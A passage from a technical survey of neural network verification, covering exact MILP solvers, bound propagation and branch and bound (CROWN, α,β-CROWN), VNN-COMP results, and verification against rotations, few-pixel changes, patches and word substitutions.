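If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. In each case, the other upper limit on y has no effect. Such inequalities are called big-M constraints because many encodings use one large constant M in place of −l and u.

An optimiser such as Gurobi first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly Planet's triangle. It splits into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 only if this relaxation does not settle the question.

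The limits l and u determine how often the optimiser has to split. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is stable, meaning that its state is the same throughout the region, and it needs no variable a. For an unstable ReLU, looser limits make the triangle larger. Suppose the only limits available for the ReLU inputs in network B were −1 and 1. Each output could then be as large as 0.5z + 0.5, their sum could reach 1, and the lower bound on the margin would fall from 0.1 to −0.4. The optimiser would then have to split to prove that the network is safe.

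Tjeng and colleagues therefore spend most of their effort on the limits. They first calculate these limits by interval arithmetic, which combines the previous layer's limits and is fast but loose. If this leaves a ReLU's state undecided, they solve linear programs to get tighter limits. They measured how much each part of the method contributed on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using an L∞ radius of 0.1.

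| Version | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs for every limit, without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s |
| Limits calculated for all possible images instead of the region | 58 s |
| One constant M instead of separate l and u | 4,598 s |

With the full method, Gurobi settled over 95% of the images without splitting on a single ReLU.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so different hardware could explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of a factor this large.

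The largest network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. The verifier took an average of 15 seconds per image and reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. This was possible because an average of only 1,906 ReLUs were unstable. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images.

A much smaller MNIST network with 500 ReLUs was harder to verify. About 298 of them were unstable, and the verifier ran out of time on 16% of the images. The training method also made a large difference. Of two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, one had 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

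Tjeng and colleagues made the 500-ReLU network easier to verify by setting small weights to zero. Zeroing 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its second reduced the share of timeouts from 16% to 3% and raised its ordinary error only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### The disagreement over discretisation

In 2017, the two groups criticised each other's methods in print. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex could scale to networks of practical size, because it encodes the full network and had handled only 300 ReLUs, while their MNIST network had 630,016 by their count. They also wrote that the benefits of working with continuous regions "are not yet clear", because nearly linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. A grid is less likely to miss adversarial examples that come from broad trends in the network's output than those in narrow pockets.

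Katz and colleagues wrote that the "safe" answers in the first version of the discretisation paper depend on the assumption that a finite set of points correctly represents an infinite region. They said Reluplex can guarantee that "there are no irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

The doubt about size was partly justified. Reluplex took hours on 300 ReLUs, which suggests that it did not scale. But encoding the full network was not the obstacle Huang and colleagues thought it was. Tjeng and colleagues encoded a network with about a sixth as many ReLUs as the one in the objection, and most of those ReLUs turned out to be stable. The number of unstable ReLUs was a better guide to difficulty than the total number. The large networks in these experiments had all been trained to be robust, which tends to make ReLUs stable, so the results do not show that an exact solver could handle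 a network of the same size without such training, let alone VGG16, where DLV had found adversarial examples.

The doubt about continuous regions has proved less justified. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, which have no natural smallest step. For digital images, Huang and colleagues were right that nothing of interest lies between neighbouring grey levels. An adversarial example from an exact solver might even stop being adversarial when its pixels are rounded to whole grey levels. But a proof for the continuous region also covers every digital image in it, and often takes much less computation. A single linear program can check a whole piece of the region, whereas a grid search has to check its points one by one. The exact solvers could therefore let every pixel of an MNIST image vary at once, which DLV and DeepGO could not do with a guarantee.

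### Measuring what attacks miss

Exact answers for every test image can also be used to evaluate other methods. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack. PGD starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, returning to the region whenever a step leaves it.

The table shows results for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes up to the given L∞ radius. An image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies it or any altered version within the radius. The last column shows the best upper bound that earlier, incomplete verifiers had proved.

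| Radius | Failures without any change | Failures PGD found | True failures | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded. It also found one for 27 of the 10,000 test images on which PGD failed at a radius of 0.1, and for 976 at 0.4. Someone who relied on PGD at the larger radius would have concluded that about 61% of the images were safe, when the true figure was 51%. The earlier verifiers underestimated the number of safe images because they could not certify many of them.

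On a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs and a radius of 2/255, PGD found failures on 48.23% of the images. The verifier found them on 49.84% and proved that the true figure was at most 50.20%, leaving 0.36% of the images undecided.

PGD missed most often when an image's nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the radius allowed. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this is because such images have fewer adversarial examples within the region, so a random starting point is less likely to lead to one. They also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius, which would make it look robust to PGD while it remained vulnerable.

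## Bounds and branching on graphics processors, 2018 to 2026

The exact solvers of 2017 spent much of their time solving linear programs on ordinary processors. From 2018, researchers replaced most of these programs with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, for all inputs in a region. Bound propagation, like running a network, consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The limits are often too loose to settle the question, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 verification competition combined bound propagation on GPUs with such splitting.

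### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to propagate bounds. Given limits for every value in one layer, the verifier finds the lower limit of a weighted sum in the next layer by using the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the upper limit. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Bounding a whole region this way takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

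Network B has the margin 0.6 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) over the region from x = 0 to x = 1. Both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4. The network is safe, but this bound doesn't prove it because it is negative. Interval arithmetic does not account for both outputs depending on the same x, so it allows both to be 0.5 at once, which no input can cause.

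Splitting the region at 0.5 is enough to prove network B safe. In each half, one ReLU is off and the other outputs at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1.

Splitting the input range takes little computation when a network has one input, but halving every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 boxes. A verifier for images therefore needs better bounds or a different way to split.

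### Linear bounds and the backward pass

A linear bound limits a neuron's output by a straight line instead of a constant. Stable ReLUs need no approximation. For an unstable one with input z, output y and limits l and u on z, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle in Planet's approximation, from (l, 0) to (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound y ≥ αz. CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the upper and lower bounds small.

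CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each output with a line. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the upper line for outputs with a negative weight and the lower line for outputs with a positive weight.
3. It replaces each ReLU input with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and adds up the terms that belong to the same output.
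4. It repeats the second and third steps until only the network's inputs are left.

The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a box is easy to find because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

In network B, each upper line is 0.5z + 0.25. With z = x − 0.5, this gives 0.5x for the first ReLU. With z = 0.5 − x, it gives 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. Both outputs have a weight of −1 in the margin, so

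margin ≥ 0.6 − 0.5x − (0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.1.

The two terms in x cancel, which could not happen with constant limits, so linear bounds prove network B safe without a split. Planet's linear program gives the same number, but CROWN computes it by substitution alone.

The upper line requires limits for each unstable neuron. CROWN can compute these one layer at a time with the same backward pass, starting from the neuron instead of the margin.

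In deeper networks, linear bounds alone are often too loose. An unstable neuron's output is 0 when its input is 0, but the upper line allows values up to −lu/(u − l), which is 0.25 for the neurons in network B. If loose bounds in an earlier layer gave an upper limit of 1 instead of 0.5, this gap would grow to 0.33. A larger gap loosens the limits in the next layer, so the errors can build up with depth. Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases removes its error and tightens the limits of the neurons that depend on it. Deeper networks usually need tight bounds as well as splits, because a verifier that combined splitting with interval bounds alone would have to examine far more cases.

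SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant in the 2026 competition, does no splitting, so its results show how much splitting adds. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with better slopes, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, while the best tools proved 139. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and the best tools proved 121. Those classifiers have many more parameters than the ACAS Xu networks, so size alone does not determine whether a problem needs splitting.

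### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines these parts into one algorithm:

1. Attack the network, for example with projected gradient descent. If the attack finds an adversarial example, report it and stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, report "safe" and stop. Otherwise, put the region on a list of open subproblems.
3. Take a subproblem from the list and split it in two, either by fixing an unstable neuron as on in one part and off in the other, or by dividing the range of an input.
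4. Bound the margin in each part. Discard the part if the bound is positive, and otherwise add it to the list.
5. Run the network on promising inputs from the open parts, and stop if one is an adversarial example.
6. Repeat from the third step. If the list is empty, report "safe". If time runs out first, stop without an answer.

Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, so researchers could improve the bounding or the splitting and keep the rest. Their own verifier, for example, used a method they called smart branching, which computes quick bounds for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest bounds (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*).

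Branch and bound is sound if all its bounds are sound, but its completeness also depends on how it splits. A network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, so splitting on neurons eventually ends. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there, and the verifier must compute the smallest margin exactly, subject to the conditions that the splits impose on the inputs. If it omits those conditions, it can run out of neurons to split without reaching an answer.

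Splitting on inputs can continue forever, because an interval can always be halved. The bounds approach the true margins as the pieces shrink, so if the smallest margin is above zero, the search eventually proves the region safe. If it is below zero, the search eventually finds an adversarial example, provided that it runs the network at a point in each piece. If it is exactly zero, the search may never finish. Networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid have the same problem, because they have no finite list of cases to check. In practice, completeness also requires exact arithmetic and, for hard problems, more time and memory than are available.

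### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois develops it. In its name, α stands for the slopes of the lower lines and β for multipliers that represent the splits, and the verifier optimises both.

A third small network, C, shows what each of them does. Its margin is

0.6 − x + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. (The −x term can pass through a second ReLU that is always on.) The margin falls from 0.6 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.5, then rises to 0.6 again, so the network is safe. The ReLU has a positive weight, so the backward pass uses its lower line and gets the bound

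0.6 − x + 2α(x − 0.5).

| Slope α | Bound on the margin | Smallest value between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 − x | −0.4, at x = 1 |
| 1 | x − 0.4 | −0.4, at x = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CROWN's rule always selects a slope of 0 or 1, and neither settles whether the network is safe, but a slope of 0.5 proves that it is. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can start with any of them, improve the bound by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure used to train networks, and stop at any time. In a larger network, it adjusts the slopes of many neurons together, including the slopes it uses to bound the intermediate layers.

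Now suppose the verifier splits on the ReLU instead of optimising the slope. With the ReLU off, the margin is 0.6 − x, and its smallest value between 0 and 1 is still −0.4, at x = 1. But x = 1 is outside this case, because the ReLU is off only if x − 0.5 is at most 0. A backward pass that sets the ReLU's output to 0 does not use this condition. As König notes, bound propagation methods generally cannot handle such constraints.

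The β multipliers bring the condition back in. For any β of at least 0, the term β(x − 0.5) is zero or negative throughout the off case. Adding it to the margin can only lower the result there, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the sum is

0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1,

so the off case is safe. With the ReLU on, the margin is x − 0.4, and adding 1 · (0.5 − x) gives 0.1 again. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes.

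For network C, the verifier could cut the interval at 0.5. But with hundreds of inputs, the condition that a neuron is off usually cuts the box at an angle. The remaining part is no longer a box, so finding the smallest value of a linear function over it would ordinarily take a linear program. With the multipliers, the verifier can keep using the original box.

The method is well suited to GPUs because all subproblems require the same matrix multiplications, with different slopes, limits and multipliers. The program can therefore bound a large batch of them together, often thousands if the network is small enough. A linear program solver can produce a tighter bound for a single subproblem, but takes much longer.

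The tool can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks, or split on inputs instead of neurons for networks with few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a rule that uses the linear bound to choose which input to split. This rule usually works better than the simpler one. Another extension, GenBaB, splits on smooth functions such as the sigmoid and trigonometric functions, so the method is no longer limited to piecewise linear networks.

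### Learning from solved cases

Plain branch and bound discards a subproblem once it has proved it safe. But the proof often contains information that would help elsewhere. Suppose the verifier has shown that no adversarial example exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the respective neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Every adversarial example that remains must then satisfy

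a₁ ≤ a₂.

A cutting plane is an added inequality that excludes some of the impossible combinations the linear approximation would otherwise allow, which tightens the bounds in other subproblems. GCP-CROWN (2022) made it possible to include cutting planes in bound propagation. A later method, BICCOS, derives them from subproblems that the verifier has already proved safe. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), the developers explain that this lets them use cutting planes on large networks without an external mixed-integer solver. BICCOS also tries to strengthen each inequality. If a proof followed ten splits but needed only two, an inequality about those two neurons rules out many more cases than one about all ten.

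NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses the same kind of information in logical form. It uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. NeuralSAT treats each ReLU's state as a true-or-false variable and assigns these variables one at a time. After each assignment, it uses bounds to check whether an adversarial example could still exist. If none can, it records a clause that forbids the combination of states responsible. In this example, the clause is "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on", so if NeuralSAT later turns neuron 1 on elsewhere in the search, it can turn neuron 2 on without examining the other case. A clause takes effect only when all but one of its neurons have a fixed state, whereas a cutting plane can improve the bounds before that. The developers say that NeuralSAT runs without tuning for particular problems.

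Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team introduced in 2025, uses the linear bounds to shrink the input region. With a slope of 0, the bound on network C's margin is 0.6 − x. Its smallest value is negative, so the usual test fails. But the bound is positive for every x below 0.6, so any adversarial example must lie between 0.6 and 1. The verifier can discard the rest of the interval and compute new limits. Between 0.6 and 1, the ReLU is always on and the margin is x − 0.4, which is at least 0.2. This proves network C safe without splitting or finding a better slope.

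Clip-and-Verify applies this idea during both input and neuron splitting, and also tightens the limits of intermediate neurons. Its developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on networks that certify the stability of control systems. Those networks have few inputs, which favours shrinking boxes, so the saving may be smaller for images.

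### Choosing where to split

The order of splits can greatly affect running time. If an early split does not make the two cases easier, the verifier does much of the same work twice. But finding the best split also takes time, because a large network can have thousands of unstable neurons.

One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would help. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then tries each split, computes the new bounds and picks the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this by simulating a further split in each of the two resulting cases before choosing. This takes longer, so the method does it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems.

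They tested the idea in two verifiers. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, runs on ordinary processors and combines a convex optimisation procedure with bound propagation. It can divide a hard problem among many processor cores. Davis and colleagues had it consider ten neurons at each of the top five levels of the tree. It scores a split by the number of other neurons whose state becomes fixed in each case. If a neurons become fixed in one case and b in the other, the score is

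ab/(a + b + 1).

This favours balanced splits. Fixing nine neurons in one case and one in the other gives a score of about 0.8, while fixing five in each gives 2.3.

The simulated splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole subproblem. If another neuron is on in both cases of a simulated split, Marabou can permanently fix it as on, even if it decides to split on a different neuron from the one it simulated. Davis and colleagues did not use this technique in α,β-CROWN, where tighter limits on a neuron's input can make its linear bounds looser. This can happen because a small change in the limits may switch the slope CROWN chooses from 0 to 1.

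The table shows how many problems Marabou solved with a 30-minute limit per problem, using either BaBSR or its own pseudo-impact rule, with and without lookahead.

| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
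| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 57% more solved instances" comes from the increase from 30 to 47 in the first row. That gain depended on the settings. Marabou solved 39 of these problems with 20 candidate neurons instead of ten, and 36 with several other settings. In most other rows, lookahead made little difference to the number solved.

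The lookahead can still save a lot of time on a hard problem. In one example from NN4Sys, it reduced the running time from 538 seconds to 66, including the seven seconds spent on the lookahead. On an easy problem, it increased the time from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB in α,β-CROWN on six image networks. Lookahead solved one more problem than FSB on two networks and the same number on the other four. Among problems that the tool proved safe by branch and bound, the average speedup was 15% to 24%, depending on the network. This smaller gain may be the more informative result, because FSB already includes one step of lookahead and α,β-CROWN was already the stronger verifier.

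### The competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. Participants and others propose benchmarks, each consisting of one or more networks and a set of properties to prove or refute. A counterexample is any input that violates the property, such as an adversarial example. Many properties concern robustness, while others concern aircraft instructions, power grids or the stability of controllers. Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits for a benchmark should total no more than six hours.

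The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers. Each team chooses among machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and one with more processor cores but no GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a GPU machine. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, but they must fix the settings before the organisers publish the final problems.

Under the scoring rules, one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 problems the same influence on the ranking as one of 1,080. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and otherwise goes into an extended track with a separate ranking.

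The 2025 regular track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 problems. The table shows the results Kaulen and colleagues report under the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples.

| Place | Tool | Score | "Safe" answers | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 95% |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 90% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 78% |
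| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 69% |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 41% |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 59% |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 53% |

PyRAT and CORA bound the network with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns shared with other values, so it captures how neurons depend on one another. NNV and nnenum use a related representation called star sets. SobolBox instead samples the network and optimises its outputs without bounding them. Its developer describes its "safe" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are not proofs, although the organisers count them in the same column as proofs.

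Under the other rule, which allows a tiny numerical tolerance in the output, NNV and nnenum swap ranks and α,β-CROWN gets the maximum score of 1,600.

Marabou, which came third in 2024, did not take part in 2025 or 2026. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The heavy penalty for wrong answers partly explains such large changes, so a tool's rank is an unreliable measure of how many problems it can solve.

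### Proofs, counterexamples and no answer

The organisers presented the latest results in July 2026. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the five highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, the tool that does not split. The last column includes wrong answers and problems from benchmarks that a tool did not enter.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexample | Neither |
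|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 (59%) | 1,182 (35%) | 6% |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 (58%) | 1,161 (34%) | 8% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 (47%) | 1,093 (32%) | 21% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 (49%) | 998 (30%) | 22% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 (30%) | 963 (29%) | 41% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 (16%) | 1,007 (30%) | 54% |

The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which its developers describe as "maybe new", with established techniques including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer solving. It finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN and received no penalties in the regular track.

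The tools differed much more in how many proofs they produced than in how many counterexamples they found. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but produced only 27% as many proofs. An ordinary attack can evidently find most counterexamples in the competition, and the more elaborate methods help mainly when no counterexample exists.

These percentages depend on the choice of problems. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 problems and 662 of the 1,182 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. Its networks classify sentences and have only 128 hidden neurons. Without safeNLP, the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved falls from 94% to 91%. The proposers of the two benchmarks with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs made them harder by removing images that CROWN could verify without splitting. On the remaining images, α,β-CROWN solved 80% and 88.5% of the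 problems, while SuperSimple found counterexamples but proved none of the problems.

Konstantin Kaulen built another 2026 benchmark from a test that did not select for difficulty. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be robust and easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%), with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. From these results, he chose 60 problems, including many slow cases and timeouts. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them safe, found counterexamples for 11, and left 22 unresolved.

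A problem that one verifier cannot solve may be solvable by another. König tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using the default settings as a non-specialist might. For CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, he ran three GPU tools, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, on 2,500 problems. At least one tool solved 2,364 of them, but only 1,048 were solved by all three. He also found that tools with similar scores in the 2022 competition often solved different problems. Someone checking a particular network may therefore gain more from running a second verifier than from giving the first one more time.

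## Rotations, blur, changed pixels and words: other families of manipulations

Most verifiers let every pixel vary independently by a small amount, which poorly describes the scratches, bad weather and camera angles that Huang and colleagues had in mind in 2016. If an image with sharp edges shifts by one pixel, the pixels along its edges can go from black to white. An L∞ region that includes the shifted image then needs a radius of 1. That region contains every possible image, so no useful classifier is safe in it. Smaller movements can also cause errors, as in the 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues, which shows a handwritten 9 that a network classifies as an 8 after its strokes bend very slightly.

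A verifier can get a guarantee for such families in two ways. If the family produces finitely many different inputs, the verifier can check them all, one by one or in groups. Otherwise, it can write the altered image as a function of a few numbers, such as an angle, and verify the network for all allowed values of those numbers.

### Checking every distinct image

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) took the first approach in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, with a tool called VeriVis. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but it has finitely many pixels, so nearby angles often give the same picture. VeriVis calculates the angles at which the picture changes and runs the network once for each distinct picture.

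To rotate an image, VeriVis moves each pixel along a circle around the centre and rounds its position to the nearest point of the pixel grid. In a 3 × 3 image, the centre pixel stays where it is. A pixel in the middle of a side moves on a circle of radius 1, and its rounded position changes at 30° and 60°. A corner pixel moves on a circle of radius 1.41, and its rounded position changes at about 24° and 66°. The image changes at four angles in each quarter turn, or 16 in a full turn, so 16 runs of the network cover every possible angle.

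Larger images have many more such angles. The table gives the maximum number of distinct pictures for a 224 × 224 image and the average time VeriVis took to check one image on the classifier VGG-19, using a laptop with a GPU.

| Change | Range | Distinct pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three directions | 3 | 1.1 s |
| Box blur (averaging over a square) | squares 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 s |
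| Brightness | up to 100 grey levels either way | 200 | 5 s |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 s |
| Contrast | half to double | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Covering part of the image with a fixed mask | any position | 33,856 | 238 s |
| Rotation | up to 2° either way | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Scaling | up to 1% either way | 244,036 | 1,799 s |

VeriVis gives an exact answer for the pictures it generates, because it runs the network on all of them. It doesn't need the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also test five commercial image recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's. As with DLV, the number of runs does not depend on the size of the network. However, each query to Google's service took about 0.9 seconds and cost $0.001. Checking all the rotations of a single image would have taken about 24 hours and cost $95, so Pei and colleagues tested the services only on changes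 with fewer variants.

Few images passed even the simplest checks. Pei and colleagues ran MobileNet, a classifier with an accuracy of 70.7%, on 100,000 ImageNet test images. Its answer did not change under any of the three reflections for 32.8% of them, although some of the reflections turn the picture upside down, which a camera on a car would rarely do. For three kinds of filter with four settings each, the share was between 28.5% and 34.6%. The paper's headline figure of 31.7% verified images matches the average of these four results.

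The brightness levels that caused errors followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the darkest and brightest versions of an image can miss errors. VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based attack. This comparison counts altered images, so it favours a tool that tests every brightness level over an attack that needs only one error per image.

Enumeration becomes impractical when a family combines several changes, because the numbers of possible versions multiply. Blur, brightness and shifts together give 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 pictures, which VGG-19 could process in a little over an hour at the speed Pei and colleagues measured. Adding rotations of up to 2° would raise the time to about 13 years.

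### A few pixels, or a patch

In a few-pixel attack, an attacker can change a small number of pixels to any value. The L0 searches described earlier look for such changes one set of pixels at a time. To prove that changing three particular pixels of an MNIST image cannot alter its classification, a verifier can let each take any value between 0 and 1 and keep the other 781 fixed. The resulting images form a box, which existing tools can check. But ruling out every three-pixel attack this way would require a separate proof for each of the 80 million sets of three pixels, and there are 2.4 trillion sets of five.

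Calzone, a verifier that Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler Cohen presented at the SPLASH conference in 2023, needs far fewer checks than testing each set of pixels separately. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the class, no change to any three of them can either, so one proof for 50 pixels covers 19,600 sets of three. About 4,100 such proofs would cover all 80 million sets of three if no two of the larger sets had three pixels in common. In practice some do, so Calzone needs more.

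A collection of larger sets that together contain every possible small set is called a covering design. Here is one for seven pixels, of which an attacker may change any two:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each of the 21 possible pairs appears in one of these sets, so seven proofs are enough instead of 21. This design is called the Fano plane.

Larger sets reduce the number of proofs needed, but each proof is less likely to succeed because more pixels can vary at once. Calzone estimates a good size by trying out sample sets. If it cannot prove that a set is safe, it covers that set with smaller ones and tries again, continuing if necessary until the sets contain only as many pixels as the attacker may change. An exact verifier can determine whether a set of that size is safe, so the procedure is sound and complete. Calzone usually finished within minutes,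 but the hardest problems with five changed pixels took hours.

Its successor, CoVerD, uses more efficient designs. These exist only for certain numbers of pixels, so CoVerD starts with a design for a larger image and deletes the surplus pixels. Deleting pixel 7 from the example above leaves {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5,6}, which still contain every pair of the remaining six. The sets now have different sizes, which affects how long the proofs take. CoVerD predicts the distribution of sizes with a formula, so it can compare many designs without constructing them. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), which introduced CoVerD, reports that it was on average up to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone and that it also produced proofs for six changed pixels.

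Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, improved the bounds. The smallest box that contains every three-pixel change lets all the pixels vary, so bounds over that box are nearly useless. Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin falls by up to 0.1 for each pixel that changes. For a 784-pixel image, it can fall by 78.4 over the box, but by at most 0.3 when only three pixels can change. They describe the smallest convex region that contains all the few-pixel changes and calculate bounds over that region. These bounds are sound, but they can still be too loose to determine whether the network is robust to such changes.

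A patch is easier to verify than scattered pixels because its pixels are adjacent, which limits where they can be. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in only 24 × 24 = 576 positions. For each position, the verifier lets the 25 covered pixels take any value and keeps the rest fixed. If all 576 proofs succeed, no patch of this size can change the class, whatever its pixel values. VeriVis also moves a mask across the image, but the mask's contents are fixed, so its check covers only one particular patch.

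### Replacing words

Word substitutions are another finite family. Pei and colleagues mention requiring that a translation not change much when synonyms replace some of the words. Someone must first list the permitted substitutes for each word. If a sentence has 20 words with five substitutes each, and at most two words may change, there are 4,851 versions including the original, and a verifier can test them all. If every word may change, there are 6^20 versions, or about 4 × 10^15.

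For the larger family, a verifier can use the vectors with which a language network represents words. It can draw a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes, then compute a lower bound on the network's margin over all the boxes together. If two synonyms have the vectors (0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3), their box also contains (0.8, 0.3), which may not represent any word. A positive bound proves that every permitted sentence keeps its class, but a negative one may be due to points that no sentence produces.

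The verifier can avoid part of this problem if it has a linear lower bound on the margin. Each word contributes separately to a linear function, so the verifier can find the worst substitute for each word independently and add the contributions. For the 20-word sentence, it evaluates 120 contributions instead of 4 × 10^15 sentences. The result is only a lower bound, because the linear function may lie well below the true margin.

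The proof covers only the substitutes on the list, which may leave out good ones. The list may also include bad ones, because a word that fits one sentence may not fit another. "Warm" may be a good substitute for "hot" in a sentence about the weather but not in one about curry. When a substitute is bad, the verifier may report a change of class that is correct.

### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

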